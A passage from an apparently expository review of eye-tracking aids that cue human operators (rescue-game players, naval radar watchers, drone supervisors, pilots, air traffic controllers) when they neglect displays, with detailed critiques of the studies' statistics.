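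This matters most for the claim that the frames reduced mental effort. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and players' pupils were smaller with helpful frames than with random ones. But pupil size did not differ significantly between helpful frames and no frames. The simplest explanation is that ignoring a meaningless red frame takes effort. Within the helpful group, players with larger pupils scored higher, so a large pupil does not seem to have been a sign of trouble.

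*Human Strategies for Multitasking, Search, and Control Improved via Real-Time Memory Aid* (2015), a companion paper on the same 42 people, examines how the frames changed players' behaviour. Players with helpful frames clicked about as often as players with none, but more of their clicks sent a robot straight to a child. Other players tended to steer their robots in short steps, which the paper calls micromanaging. They also looked more at the panels in the middle of the screen, while players with helpful frames spread their gaze more evenly.

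The companion paper also checked that people followed the frames. Players reached the framed panel faster in the later rounds. If they had ignored the frames and chosen panels at random, a frame should have stayed up longer as the number of panels grew, because each look would have been less likely to land on the framed one.

The most quotable result is that the frames help more when there are more panels. But everyone played the rounds in the same order, so people had the most practice with the frames by the ten-panel round. Some of the increased benefit may come from learning to trust the frames. Four panels may also be easy enough to track without help. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

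### Reading significance off error bars

Taylor and colleagues present most of their results as graphs with bars extending one standard error above and below each group's average. (The standard error estimates how much an average would vary from one sample of people to the next.) They incorrectly call it conservative to conclude that two groups differ significantly, at about p < .03 in a one-tailed test, whenever the groups' bars do not overlap.

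Their formula divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of only one of them, which leaves out the uncertainty in the other. When the groups have the same size and spread, the right divisor is √2 times as large.

Suppose the bars just touch, so that the averages are two standard errors apart. The published formula gives t = 2, which corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .03 with 14 people in each group (42 divided by three). But the correct value is t = 2/√2 = 1.41, which gives a one-tailed p of about .085, or .17 in the more usual two-tailed test.

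The same point in terms of effect sizes makes it possible to check individual results. With 14 people per group, the bars separate once the difference exceeds about 0.53 standard deviations, but a two-tailed test needs about 0.78 to reach p < .05. The companion paper repeats the mistaken rule but also lists its effect sizes. These are two of its measures:

| Panels | Clicks sending a robot straight to a child, helpful vs no frames | The same, helpful vs random frames | Micromanaging, helpful vs no frames |
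|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

Compared with no frames, the increase in direct clicks is statistically significant at eight, nine and ten panels. At seven, the error bars don't overlap, but the increase isn't significant. The same is true of the reduction in micromanaging at eight, nine and ten panels (p between about .12 and .16), and with fewer panels that reduction is tiny. It may well be real, but these data don't establish it.

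The main result is better supported. With groups this small, a benefit of one standard deviation gives a p-value of about .014 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. So the frames probably helped with seven or more panels, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. Similar results in several rounds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people played every round, and a group that happened to contain better players would lead in all of them.

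### When neglect is a poor guide to need

The frames are useful only if a panel is more likely to need attention the longer the person has ignored it. This is roughly true in the game, because victims keep appearing and no floor matters more than another.

The assumption can be made exact in a simple case. If new events arrive in a panel at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one has arrived in the t seconds since the last look is:

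P = 1 − e^(−λt)

When λ is the same for every panel, the panel with the largest t also has the largest P, so the red frame marks the right panel. When the rates differ, it may mark the wrong one. Suppose one panel gets an event every 10 seconds on average and another every 100 seconds. The player looked at the busy panel 5 seconds ago and the quiet one 30 seconds ago. The chance that something is waiting is 39% in the busy panel and 26% in the quiet one, but the frame goes around the quiet one.

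A better rule would multiply each panel's P by the harm of leaving an event there unattended, and frame the panel with the highest product. These two factors are the expectancy and value of the SEEV model. The rule would be less simple, because the designer would have to supply a rate and a level of harm for each panel. Taylor and colleagues were already working on a version that gives some panels more weight than others.

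Weights don't help when a change comes just after the operator has looked. A commander with ten drones, each in its own panel, might glance at one a second before artillery destroys it. That panel then goes to the back of the queue. If the commander follows the frames and spends two seconds on each of the other nine panels, the frame won't return to the lost drone for about 18 seconds, whereas an ordinary alarm would go off at once. Following the frames could even draw the commander's attention away from a drone that is visibly in trouble.

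I would therefore still use alarms for events that software can detect, and use such frames for events that it can't. If ten drones send back live video and no program can reliably pick out a person waving from a roof, somebody has to watch all ten feeds, and the frames can help that person divide their attention evenly.

Even then, the eye tracker may not be necessary. A frame could move around the panels in a fixed order at a steady pace, or go to the panel the player clicked least recently. Taylor and colleagues built a similar aid that tracks the mouse instead of the eyes, but the experiment didn't include it. The mouse might work nearly as well in a game that requires constant clicking, but it would be a much poorer guide for someone who mostly watches.

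### Brightening contacts on a naval radar

On a warship, one crew member watches a radar display to work out which of the surrounding vessels, or contacts, might be a threat. In 2009, Bosse and colleagues designed software that brightens the contacts this person is wrongly ignoring. Unlike the red frames, the brightening depends on how important each contact is. The software compares an estimate of where the person's attention is with a model of where it ought to be. Van Maanen describes it in detail in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010).

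The estimate starts from how conspicuous each location on the screen is. The software adds up features such as brightness and colour, each with its own weight, to get a potential P. It then reduces P according to the distance r between the location and the point of gaze:

A_new = P / (1 + α·r²)

The constant α sets how steeply attention falls off with distance and can differ between people. The software rescales these values so that they add up to the person's total attention. Finally, it mixes the result with the previous estimate, because attention does not vanish from a place the instant the eyes leave it:

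A(t) = λ·A(t − 1) + (1 − λ)·A_norm(t)

Here A_norm is the rescaled value and λ, which has nothing to do with the event rate above, sets how slowly the estimate changes.

For example, suppose two equally conspicuous contacts are three units apart, with α = 1, λ = 0.8 and a total attention of 1. While the operator looks steadily at the first contact, it gets 91% of the attention and the second gets 9%. If the gaze jumps to the second contact, the estimate for the first falls to 75% after one step and 36% after five. The effect of a single look therefore fades gradually, whereas the basic gaze-triggered loop treats one look as conclusive.

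Because brightness is part of P, brightening a contact raises the formula's estimate of attention to it even if the operator's eyes have not moved. In the example, tripling the second contact's potential raises its share from 9% to 23% with the gaze still on the first. A badly tuned system could therefore register the cue as successful and withdraw it before the operator had looked.

#### A promising test with too little behind it

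The trial used a simplified version of the naval task. The operator had to keep the five most threatening of 24 contacts marked, judging threat by speed, heading, distance and whether the contact was in a shipping lane. In one episode, the operator was neglecting an important area 39 seconds into the trial, and the software brightened a contact there. Four seconds later, the operator was looking at the contact and the software had stopped brightening it.

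Performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.871 over ten minutes with highlighting and 0.854 over ten minutes without it. The reported difference is highly significant (t = 10.46, p < .001), but the test's 5,632 degrees of freedom come from treating every reading, nearly five per second, as a separate observation. The readings are far from independent, because a contact that the operator has wrongly marked stays wrong for many readings in a row. The data also apparently come from a single person, who seems to have done the session without highlighting first, so practice could easily account for a difference of 0.017.

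The gaze results are also weaker than they look. When the operator was neglecting something important, their gaze moved closer to it within three seconds in 88% of cases with the brightening and about 80% without it. Moving closer is an easy standard to meet, because the eyes are always moving and many movements will bring them closer by chance.

#### The follow-up with 40 students

Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen later ran a much better experiment, reported in *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support*. Forty students did the same kind of task, and 38 provided usable data. Each did four ten-minute sessions in a balanced order, one without help and one with each of three kinds of highlighting.

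| What the software highlighted | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.6 |
| The five contacts it ranked as most threatening | 89.2 |
| Five contacts whose marking the student might need to change | 87.3 |
| The same five, but only those getting little attention | 87.2 |

In the third kind, the software picked out the two least threatening contacts that the student had marked and the three most threatening ones that the student had not. These were the most likely mistakes, so they were worth checking again. The fourth kind also used the attention model to leave out any contact that the student already seemed to be attending to.

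Van Maanen and colleagues expected students to score highest with the adaptive versions, because they could not simply copy an answer from them. Instead, students scored clearly lower with both adaptive versions than with the plain list of five (p < .001 for both), and no higher than with no help. They scored higher with the plain list than with no help, but the published p-value for that comparison (below .001) is wrong, because the reported t of 2.53 corresponds to a p of about .01.

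The plain list performed best even though the researchers had deliberately corrupted the ranking that all three versions used, so that on average about half of the top five contacts were wrong. The contacts they swapped in ranked only just below the ones they removed, and such near misses lost few points, so following the list blindly was still a decent strategy. It would be a worse one if the software sometimes missed the most dangerous ship on the screen.

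Comparing the plain list with the other versions is not a fair test of using gaze, because the list gave students an answer while the other versions gave them something to check. The last two rows of the table allow a fair comparison because they differ only in whether the software used its estimate of attention. The version that used it scored 0.2 points lower. Given the published averages and spreads, the attention model is unlikely to have added more than about 0.7 points, less than half of what the plain list added.

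The students also reported no significant difference in how well they understood or how much they trusted the three kinds of highlighting. Van Maanen and colleagues suspect that the adaptive versions were still harder to use, which seems right to me. A student can accept a highlight that means "this is a threat" without further thought, but has to recheck the speed, heading and distance when it means "you may have this wrong". If the highlight disappears whenever the student pays attention to it, they lose it while they are still deciding.

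### Map cues for drone supervisors

Between 2013 and 2016, Florian Fortmann and colleagues developed a comparable system for people supervising several highly automated drones. An eye tracker helps the software assess which information on the display needs attention, and cues on the map then guide the supervisor to it. In *SA-Based Guidance to Aid UAV Swarm Supervisory Control* (Fortmann, 2013), three experts judged an early prototype's usability, effect on safety and market prospects.

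An early evaluation showed that users' acceptance of the cues depended heavily on how the cues looked. Fortmann and Boll (2014), in *Designing a visual cue invocation scheme to aid monitoring behavior*, therefore asked users to design them. Twelve people sketched ideas on paper, and six participants, new or returning, then adjusted working cues on the display itself. Appearance matters more for these cues than for an alarm that sounds twice a day, because they guide attention continuously and are part of the map for the whole shift.

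In *Development and Evaluation of an Assistant System to Aid Monitoring Behavior*, Fortmann and Mengeringhausen (2014) report two studies whose measures included situation awareness, workload, user acceptance and market potential. The system had positive effects on many of the measures, but not all. Fortmann (2016) sums up the whole project in *Augmenting monitoring performance during multi-UAV supervisory control with adaptive displays* and claims improvements in monitoring performance and situation awareness, but does not claim that workload improved.

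That pattern makes sense because a cue can save the supervisor a search but also prompts them to look at something they might otherwise have skipped, so better monitoring may take more work. The naval follow-up is also a reason for some caution about the gains, since highlighting can help people even when the gaze data contributes nothing.

### A light that reports how well the person is monitoring

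Besides marking neglected items on the map, Fortmann's project tried a light at the edge of the supervisor's vision that shows how well they are keeping up. Fortmann's thesis treats these as separate strategies. The map cues support the search for information, and the light supports the supervisor's awareness of their own monitoring.

Like other signals at the edge of vision, the light does not cover the map and can convey little detail. The lack of detail matters less here because the light shows only one quantity, but a supervisor who learns that their monitoring has slipped still has to find out what they missed.

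Whether supervisors can correct a lapse in attention without being shown what they missed depends on why it happened. Tired supervisors usually know which drones to check but have stopped checking them, so a reminder may be enough. Others may wrongly believe that a drone on autopilot needs no watching. If a light signals that their attention is getting worse, they may only check the other drones more often. A cue on the map would direct them to the neglected drone.

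Supervisors can also learn to game the light, because it responds to where they look. They could sweep their eyes across every drone until the light improved, without taking much in. The red frames in the rescue game have the same loophole, but using it would have shown up in the game score.

Fortmann, Müller and colleagues held a focus group to decide what the light should indicate and how to encode it (*Supporting Situation Awareness with Peripheral Feedback on Monitoring Behavior*, 2014). They developed light patterns with four experts and then installed a prototype in a German drone manufacturer's laboratory, where three drone experts tried it (*Expert-based Design and Evaluation of an Ambient Light Display*, 2015). They concluded that the prototype can support adequate monitoring and does not affect workload.

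Three people are enough to tell whether a prototype is promising, but not to show that it leaves workload unchanged. In an ordinary paired test with three people, the average change must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to reach significance. So the light could add a lot to workload without the test detecting it.

### Choosing the remedy

Different causes of neglect may call for different help, so the software could try to identify the cause first. A prototype for naval air defence, published in 2017, does this by looking for signs of high workload, attention on the wrong task and fatigue from long monotonous work. It intervenes only if the operator's performance has also dropped, because the designers wanted to let operators recover by themselves and feared that earlier help would make them complacent.

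The remedy then depends on the problem:

- **High workload.** The software takes over the least urgent task, identifying distant contacts, and marks each of its answers with a red badge until the operator has checked it.
- **Attention on the wrong task.** An arrow attached to the mouse pointer points to the contact with the highest priority, and disappears when the operator selects it.
- **Fatigue.** An alarm sounds, on the assumption that a drowsy operator might not notice an arrow.

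An overloaded operator thus gets fewer tasks instead of another signal, whereas the red frames and the naval brightening cannot reduce the number of tasks. However, this requires a much longer chain of inference, because the software must correctly detect a problem, identify its cause and choose a remedy.

Three people tried the prototype. Two found the arrow very helpful and the third found it somewhat disturbing. A programming error set off the alarm for one of them after they had done the task correctly. Two said that the help sometimes seemed to appear at random. A user can work out the rule behind a red frame in a minute, but a system that weighs performance, workload and fatigue before it acts is much harder to predict.

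A later experiment tested five kinds of help separately on 24 people: context-sensitive advice, automation, rescheduling of tasks, visual cues and removal of clutter from the display. Two significantly shortened the episodes in which the software classified the operator as overloaded or attending to the wrong thing, and two more showed a trend in that direction. Shorter episodes do not necessarily mean better work, because the software's workload estimate depends partly on how many tasks are waiting. Any help that removes tasks from the queue will therefore tend to end an episode, even if the operator does the remaining tasks no better.

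## Spoken alerts for pilots who have not seen a change

A computer voice can tell a pilot that an instrument has changed since they last looked at it. *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2021) tested such a voice on ten pilots in a fighter-jet simulator. With the voice, the pilots held their speed better and no longer took a long time to see the occasional warning or message. But every pilot flew first without the voice and then with it, and the detection times suggest that practice or chance explains part of the gain.

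A voice reaches pilots wherever they are looking, but it also interrupts them, which makes each false alert more costly.

### Timing the gaps between looks

The simplest way to judge a pilot's monitoring is to time how long each instrument goes without a look, much as was done for the red frames in the rescue game. *Intelligent cockpit* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2018) describes a Flight Eye Tracking Assistant that compares a pilot's scanning with a database of how 16 airline pilots normally scan their instruments. If the pilot departs too far from the normal pattern, for example by not looking at the speed for too long, a voice draws attention to the neglected instrument.

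Five airline pilots tried the assistant during simulated landings. Its spoken alerts redirected their gaze to critical instruments, but Schwerd and Schulte note that the pilots flew no better and found the false alarms a problem. A study of five people could have detected only a very large improvement. In a training experiment at Delft, people who practised with an active "gaze director" changed their scanning more than a comparison group, but their flying got worse, so changing where people look is evidently not enough to improve their flying.

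Normal scanning also varies. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which gaze alone could distinguish the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring. A database would need at least separate norms for the two roles.

#### Allowing for the phase of flight

A-PiMod, a European research project, set different standards for each phase of flight. Fortmann, Suck and colleagues, in *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*, asked a pilot how relevant each display is in each phase, from 0 to 1, and how long a crew can safely ignore it. Their software uses the answers to score each display's demand for attention. With both of its adjustable weights set to 1, the formula is:

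demand = relevance × (1 − attendedness)

Attendedness falls from 1, just after a look, to 0, when the pilot has ignored the display for the maximum time. (Fortmann and colleagues define it as the time since the last look divided by the maximum, but the formula only works with 1 minus that ratio.)

During cruise, the main flight display has a relevance of 0.7 and a maximum of 120 seconds without a look. After 60 seconds, its demand is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. During landing, its relevance is 1 and its maximum is 10 seconds, so its demand reaches 0.5 after 5 seconds and 1 after 10. When a display's demand gets high enough, a coloured notice appears on a tablet in the middle of the cockpit. The pilot can also open a view with a bar for each display.

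Fortmann and colleagues had in mind accidents like the crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in the Everglades in 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a burnt-out landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft slowly lost height, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. On approach, the main flight display's demand for attention reaches its maximum after 30 seconds without a look, so the software could have detected that the crew were neglecting it.

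It is less certain that the crew would have seen the notice. By the pilot's ratings, a crew can ignore the tablet for 60 seconds on approach and three minutes during landing. An altitude alert sounded on Flight 401, but the aircraft still crashed.

Fortmann and colleagues planned a test in which they would tell pilots to neglect certain displays. Such a test can show whether the software detects neglect, but not whether an alert would get the attention of a crew absorbed in something else. They acknowledge that one pilot's ratings are not very reliable, and that an experienced pilot on a familiar route may have good reason to look at the navigation display less often.

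A more basic weakness of timing is that the time since a pilot last read an instrument doesn't show whether its value has changed. A pilot can safely leave a steady instrument unread for minutes, but a value they read two seconds ago may already be wrong.

### Comparing the last value seen with the current one

Schwerd and Schulte's measure, awareness deviation, depends on how far an instrument has changed since the pilot's last look instead of how long ago that look was. The software stores the value that the instrument showed at the time. It then calculates the gap d between that value and the current one, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

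AD = 1 − e^(−|d|/c)

The constant c is the gap that the designer considers substantial for that instrument. Schwerd and Schulte set it at 30 knots for speed. An alert requires an awareness deviation above 0.6, so e^(−|d|/30) has to fall below 0.4, which happens when the gap |d| exceeds 30 × ln(2.5), or about 27 knots.

For a warning light or a message, the gap is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if something has. With c = 1, an unseen change gives a deviation of 0.63, just over the limit. These were the settings in the experiment:

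| Information | Constant c | Gap that triggers the timer | Delay before the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 feet | 183 feet | 2 seconds |
| Speed | 30 knots | 27 knots | 2 seconds |
| Route | 3,000 metres | 2,750 metres | 3 seconds |
| Warning or message | 1 | Any unseen change | 5 seconds |

For each piece of information, the software repeats these steps:

1. Take the value on display at the pilot's most recent fixation on the instrument.
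2. Take the current value from the aircraft's systems.
3. Calculate the gap and the awareness deviation.
4. If the deviation is 0.6 or less, reset the timer and return to the first step.
5. If it is above 0.6, start the timer, unless it is already running.
6. When the timer passes the delay, speak a keyword such as "speed" or "altitude", and reset the timer.

Suppose a pilot last saw a speed of 300 knots. If a gust slows the aircraft to 280, the deviation is 0.49 and the voice stays silent. If the speed drops to 270, the deviation is 0.63, and the voice says "speed" after two seconds unless the deviation returns to zero first. That happens if the pilot glances at the instrument, which changes the stored value to 270, or if the speed recovers to 300 by itself. Until one of these happens, the voice repeats the word about every two seconds, because the last step resets the timer.

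The exponential does not affect when the spoken alerts play. A rule that triggered "speed" once the gap had stayed above 27 knots for two seconds would produce exactly the same alerts. The formula is useful because it puts knots, feet and metres on a common scale and keeps one very large gap from dominating an average.

### Ten pilots in a jet simulator

Half of the ten participants were professional pilots, and their experience ranged from 500 to 29,000 flying hours. After about an hour of training, each flew for half an hour without the voice and then for half an hour with it. They followed a route on a map and held a target altitude and speed by hand. About 3.5 times a minute, a simulated gust changed either the altitude or the speed. Visibility was poor, so pilots could detect the change only by reading the numbers. Each flight also included two system warnings and five or six messages,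 some of which set new targets.

In the flight without the voice, pilots with a higher average awareness deviation also made larger errors, with correlations of 0.88 for altitude, 0.75 for speed and 0.65 for the route. These correlations support the measure less than they seem to, because a pilot who lets the speed wander will have larger errors and also larger changes in speed between looks, even if they look at the instrument as often as everyone else.

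Speed errors fell significantly with the spoken alerts (p = .0004). Altitude errors also fell (p = .084) and route errors rose (p = .11), but neither change was significant. The later journal version, *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2024), describes this as an improvement in two tasks and harm to the third.

They also measured how long pilots took to look at the relevant instrument after each change. The table gives the averages in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets:

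| Change | Without the voice | With the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 (1.04) | 0.83 (0.75) |
| Speed | 1.25 (1.56) | 1.09 (1.19) |
| Route | 1.01 (1.84) | 1.70 (2.74) |
| Warning | 3.96 (11.86) | 1.23 (0.94) |
| Message | 7.93 (22.49) | 3.18 (3.45) |

The averages for warnings and messages fell mainly because the longest delays disappeared. That is what a good gaze-triggered alert should do.

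#### What the voice can't have done

For warnings, however, the voice almost certainly played no direct part. It waits five seconds before announcing a warning, and in the second flight pilots took an average of 1.23 seconds to look at the 20 warnings, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Given those figures, at most one look could have taken more than five seconds, and only if the other 19 all took almost exactly the same time as each other.

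The long average in the first flight could easily come from one lapse. If pilots looked at 19 warnings after about 1.3 seconds each and at the other one after 54 seconds, the average is 3.96 seconds and the standard deviation is about 11.9, which matches the published figures. A spoken alert would have been very useful to a pilot who missed a warning for nearly a minute. But apparently nobody had such a lapse in the second flight, so the experiment doesn't show how well the spoken alert works when one happens.

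The voice probably announced some of the messages, because the times varied enough for several to exceed five seconds. But two messages that each went unseen for about two minutes in the first flight would account for most of the difference.

For speed, the average time to look fell by 0.16 seconds. If half of the gusts affected speed, this reduction adds up to about eight seconds over the half hour. The longest delays became rarer, and the spread of times fell significantly for both speed and altitude. But speed errors improved very consistently from pilot to pilot, which is hard to attribute to the spoken alerts because they followed only a minority of gusts. By the second flight, pilots had spent half an hour correcting for gusts and had probably become better at it.

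Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that, because the order was fixed, practice could also explain the results. Unlike in the convoy study, the data cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the system. They also call it somewhat unfair to compare their system with no support.

Practice can't explain why route tracking got worse. Calls of "speed" and "altitude" may have drawn pilots' attention away from the map, or pilots may have stopped trusting the route alerts because some came when they were on course. The decline may also be partly chance, because six of the ten pilots made no route errors in the first flight, so their results could only stay the same or get worse.

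#### What the pilots thought

Most pilots found the alerts helpful, about frequent enough and not disturbing, but they rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it low. Some complained that they got alerts when their altitude, speed and route were all within limits, and lost trust after a few of these. Others thought a voice should announce only critical situations, not small deviations. Schwerd and Schulte also observed more stress in pilots who were already busy.

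The pilots knew that the second flight had an alerting system but not how it worked, so some of their confusion was avoidable. An airline would train its crews to use such a system. Training could make the alerts less confusing, but pilots who know that the voice responds to their gaze might change where they look.

### What the aircraft's state adds

Including the aircraft's state prevents the needless alerts and missed changes that come from judging pilots by time alone. If the speed stays at 300 knots, the gap stays at zero, and the pilot hears nothing however long they look elsewhere. If a gust hits just after a look, the pilot gets an alert within a few seconds, while a system that only tracks the time since the last look would still count the instrument as recently checked.

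But the measure counts every change since the last look as a surprise. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute moves 183 feet in 11 seconds, so a pilot in a planned descent would hear "altitude" about 13 seconds after each look, even though they knew the altitude was falling. Schwerd (2023) reports in *Maschinelle Abschätzung von Situationsbewusstsein zur Umsetzung eines adaptiven Assistenzsystems*, a doctoral thesis on the system, that the measure went wrong mainly when people could anticipate a change.

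This may also be why the route alerts were so unreliable. The list of distance formulas suggests that the software compared the aircraft's current position with its position at the last look. At 300 knots, an aircraft covers 2,750 metres in 18 seconds. If the software worked this way, a pilot exactly on course would have heard "route" after about 21 seconds without looking at the map.

Schwerd and Schulte suggest longer delays for predictable changes. A designer could also replace the last value the pilot saw with the value the pilot should now expect. In a steady descent, that would be the last altitude seen minus the rate of descent multiplied by the time since the pilot looked. The gap between the expected and actual altitude would then stay near zero until the aircraft did something unexpected.

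A further improvement would be to check for an actual error, so that the voice says "speed" only if the speed is out of range and the pilot has not seen it change. Schwerd and Schulte left this check out to see how the basic measure behaved. The check would prevent the alerts that pilots complained about most, but it requires software that has the correct value, and such software could also give a plain alert without an eye tracker.

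These alerts don't help a pilot who looks at a changed value but does not act on it. Suppose the pilot glances at a speed of 270 knots, then turns to the map without correcting it. The stored value is now 270, the same as the current speed, so the system gives no spoken alert while the aircraft stays at that speed. Nine pilots in the 747 study also looked but did not act.

Tracker error would also matter more in a real cockpit. In the experiment, the average error was about 1 degree and the instruments were far apart, but on a real flight display a look at the altitude could reset the stored speed. *Interaction-based Implicit Calibration of Eye-Tracking* tested calibrating the tracker from the pilot's normal use of the cockpit instead of through a separate procedure, but the median error was 2 to 4 degrees, or about 2.5 to 5 cm on a display 70 cm away. Türetken, Saeedi and colleagues, in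 *Real Time Eye Gaze Tracking for Human Machine Interaction in the Cockpit*, add that cockpit cameras have to cope with extreme changes in light and a wide field of view.

### A voice or a visual cue

A pilot can hear a spoken alert while looking out of the window, and the alert covers nothing on the display. But it interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, even if the change is minor. Spoken alerts also have to play one at a time, while two symbols can appear on a map at once. And people absorbed in a demanding task can fail to hear an alarm, which researchers call inattentional deafness.

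Schwerd and Schulte tried both channels in a follow-up, *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*. They interviewed eight fighter pilots about the decisions they make in flight and the information each decision requires, and used the interviews to develop 12 kinds of cue. Some were computer-generated messages and others were marks on the tactical map. Three German Air Force pilots then received two hours of training and a full explanation of the system before flying three simulated missions.

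The pilots liked the cues overall and found the marks on the map especially helpful. They were less happy with long messages. They also thought cues should appear only when pilots had to act, not whenever there was something they should know.

In a few situations, pilots stopped checking a display because they relied on spoken alerts to tell them what it showed. That could be a sensible division of labour, but it makes their gaze a less reliable sign of what they know. A pilot who hears that a drone has changed course knows it without looking. Unless the software takes the spoken alert into account, it will still treat the pilot as unaware and may produce another alert.

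The trigger also worked badly when pilots concentrated on one demanding task. Their awareness of everything else went out of date, so the software gave more cues when the pilots were most likely to ignore them. Schwerd and Schulte propose holding cues back until the pilot has finished the task, or interrupting more forcefully if the matter is critical.

#### When a white ring is too subtle

The halo system by Michanetzi and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its visual cues are easy to miss. An early version used a single screen, but the task proved too simple, so the team added a second screen with a flight simulator. Michanetzi reports that pilot feedback on this version showed a need for more noticeable cues under high workload. *Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness During Flight Through an Eye-Tracking Assisted Adaptive Interface* (Michanetzi, Minas and colleagues, 2025) proposes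 a redesign that adds sound and places one screen above the other, as in a cockpit.

*Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness with Eye Tracking* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with 40 people, some of whom also missed the white rings during stressful manoeuvres. Suggested improvements again included flashing cues and sound.

The test with 34 people did vary the order of the two conditions. Half of the participants detected more symbols with the halos, 38.9% detected more without them, and 11.1% did equally well either way. These percentages fit a group of 18 or 36, not 34. This split could easily arise by chance.

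Michanetzi and colleagues found that the halos improved detection in the second half of the screen, where they appear. Since the overall totals were similar with and without them, participants may have found fewer symbols in the first half when they had the halos. Some said they could concentrate on flying because they knew the system would highlight anything they missed, so perhaps they searched less. The conclusion that the halos counteract fatigue does not follow, because the analysis compares two halves of the screen, not the beginning and end of the flight.

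#### An arrow at the point of gaze

A visual cue can also appear where the person is looking. ICUa, a research platform from Royal Holloway, University of London, does this in a simplified cockpit task. The user resets lights and scales, keeps a drifting target centred and maintains the fuel level in two tanks. In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues assigned a small program, or agent, to each of these three tasks. Each agent monitors its task and the user's gaze. If the task needs attention, the agent can highlight that part of the screen and draw an arrow at the point of gaze.

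Durant and colleagues were concerned about "misplaced salience", in which several alerts at once leave the user to work out which matters most. In a later user test, the agents therefore gave guidance for only one task at a time. The guidance appeared when a task had been failing for two seconds and disappeared when the user looked at that task. This trigger checks for an actual error, a step that Schwerd and Schulte left out.

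The test had 24 participants, but eye-tracker failures left only 13 for the main comparison. In the difficult condition, their tasks spent a total of 67 seconds in failure with guidance and 72 seconds without it (p = .56). The published statistics are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 23 seconds to an increase of about 13. The comparison also appears to leave out failures longer than ten seconds, which guidance should shorten most.

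Participants often seem to have ignored the guidance. On two of the tasks, it stayed on the screen for three to four seconds on average, and sometimes for more than 17. While it was visible, 43% of movements between tasks went to the failing task, compared with 30% during all the time that something was failing. This is weak evidence that the arrow attracted attention, because the guidance appears only when the user is looking at one of the other two tasks, and a user who switched at random would then go to the failing one half the time.

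The result suggests that people won't always respond to a cue, even when it appears where they are looking. In the difficult condition without guidance, participants had a failing task 67% of the time, so they may have seen the arrow and decided to finish what they were doing. A spoken alert might have been harder to ignore, but it would not have given them more time.

None of these cockpit studies compared spoken and visual versions of the same gaze-triggered cue. Lounis and colleagues have suggested using gaze to choose between the two. For example, the software could highlight an instrument if the pilot is looking at the display that contains it, and use a spoken alert only if the pilot is looking elsewhere. That would reserve speech for cases where a visual cue is most likely to fail.

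The ICUa researchers also propose "silent" agents, which would record when guidance would have appeared but not show it. In all of these experiments, silent agents would let researchers compare what people do after an alert with what they do at the same kind of moment without one.

### Taking the controls

Air-Guardian, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes over the flying instead of giving a cue. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained a neural network on two hours of expert flying in a simulator and calculated which parts of the view most influenced its decisions. If the centre of that area is too far from where the pilot is looking, the network takes control. Six people with no training in the task each flew ten rounds with the system and ten without it, and the collision rate was 23% with it and 46% without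 it. But the network may simply fly better than untrained people do. To show that gaze identifies the right moments to intervene, Yin and colleagues would need to compare the system with a network that takes over equally often at random times. A pilot who looks somewhere else may also have seen a danger that the network has not detected, and an unnecessary takeover is much harder to ignore than a spoken alert. The system can also fail to intervene when it should, because it does not check the pilot's commands when the pilot is looking close to the area that most influences the network.

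## Guidance for air traffic controllers and security camera operators

Air traffic controllers and security camera operators both watch crowded displays for the few events that need their attention, but their software differs in what it can detect. An air traffic system tracks every aircraft and can calculate that two of them will come too close. An ordinary camera system only shows pictures, so a gaze-based aid can detect that the operator has not looked at a camera's feed, but not whether anything has happened in front of that camera.

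Researchers have tested gaze-triggered cues with professionals in both jobs. Five air traffic controllers liked the cues they tried, and most wanted them at work, but four airport security operators rated their system's cues low for usefulness. Neither trial measured whether people caught more events with the cues than without them.

### Cues that grow stronger until the controller looks

In an earlier European project called MINIMA, a semi-transparent circle appeared on any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for a certain time, regardless of what the aircraft was doing. *Please have a Look here*, by Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues, describes a prototype from the German Aerospace Center that also requires an event before it cues the controller. It covers handovers, in which one controller passes an aircraft to another, and alerts for conflicts between aircraft, whether imminent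 (short-term) or predicted some minutes ahead (medium-term).

If the controller looks at the aircraft in time, the display doesn't change. Otherwise, after a delay that depends on the type of event, the software draws a rectangular frame around the aircraft's label on the radar screen. If the controller still doesn't look, the software adds a round, semi-transparent spotlight, and finally gives the spotlight a glowing coloured rim. For short-term conflicts, the software draws the frame immediately.

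The cue stays at the event, so the design makes it more salient when the event is farther from where the controller is looking. An experiment by Imbert and colleagues, which Ohneiser and colleagues cite, gives this some support. On large displays, people found an aircraft faster when it was marked with concentric circles, a pulsating box or a change in background opacity, and movement worked better than colour.

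The cue disappears when the controller looks at the aircraft or moves the mouse over its label. For a conflict, it disappears only after they have looked at every aircraft involved. A look counts if it lands within a few centimetres of an aircraft, so controllers can move about in their seats, but one look can count for several aircraft. That weakens the rule for conflicts, because two aircraft about to come too close are usually near each other on the screen. One controller zoomed out to a map of all of Europe to see whether the software would mark every aircraft in the middle as noticed at once.

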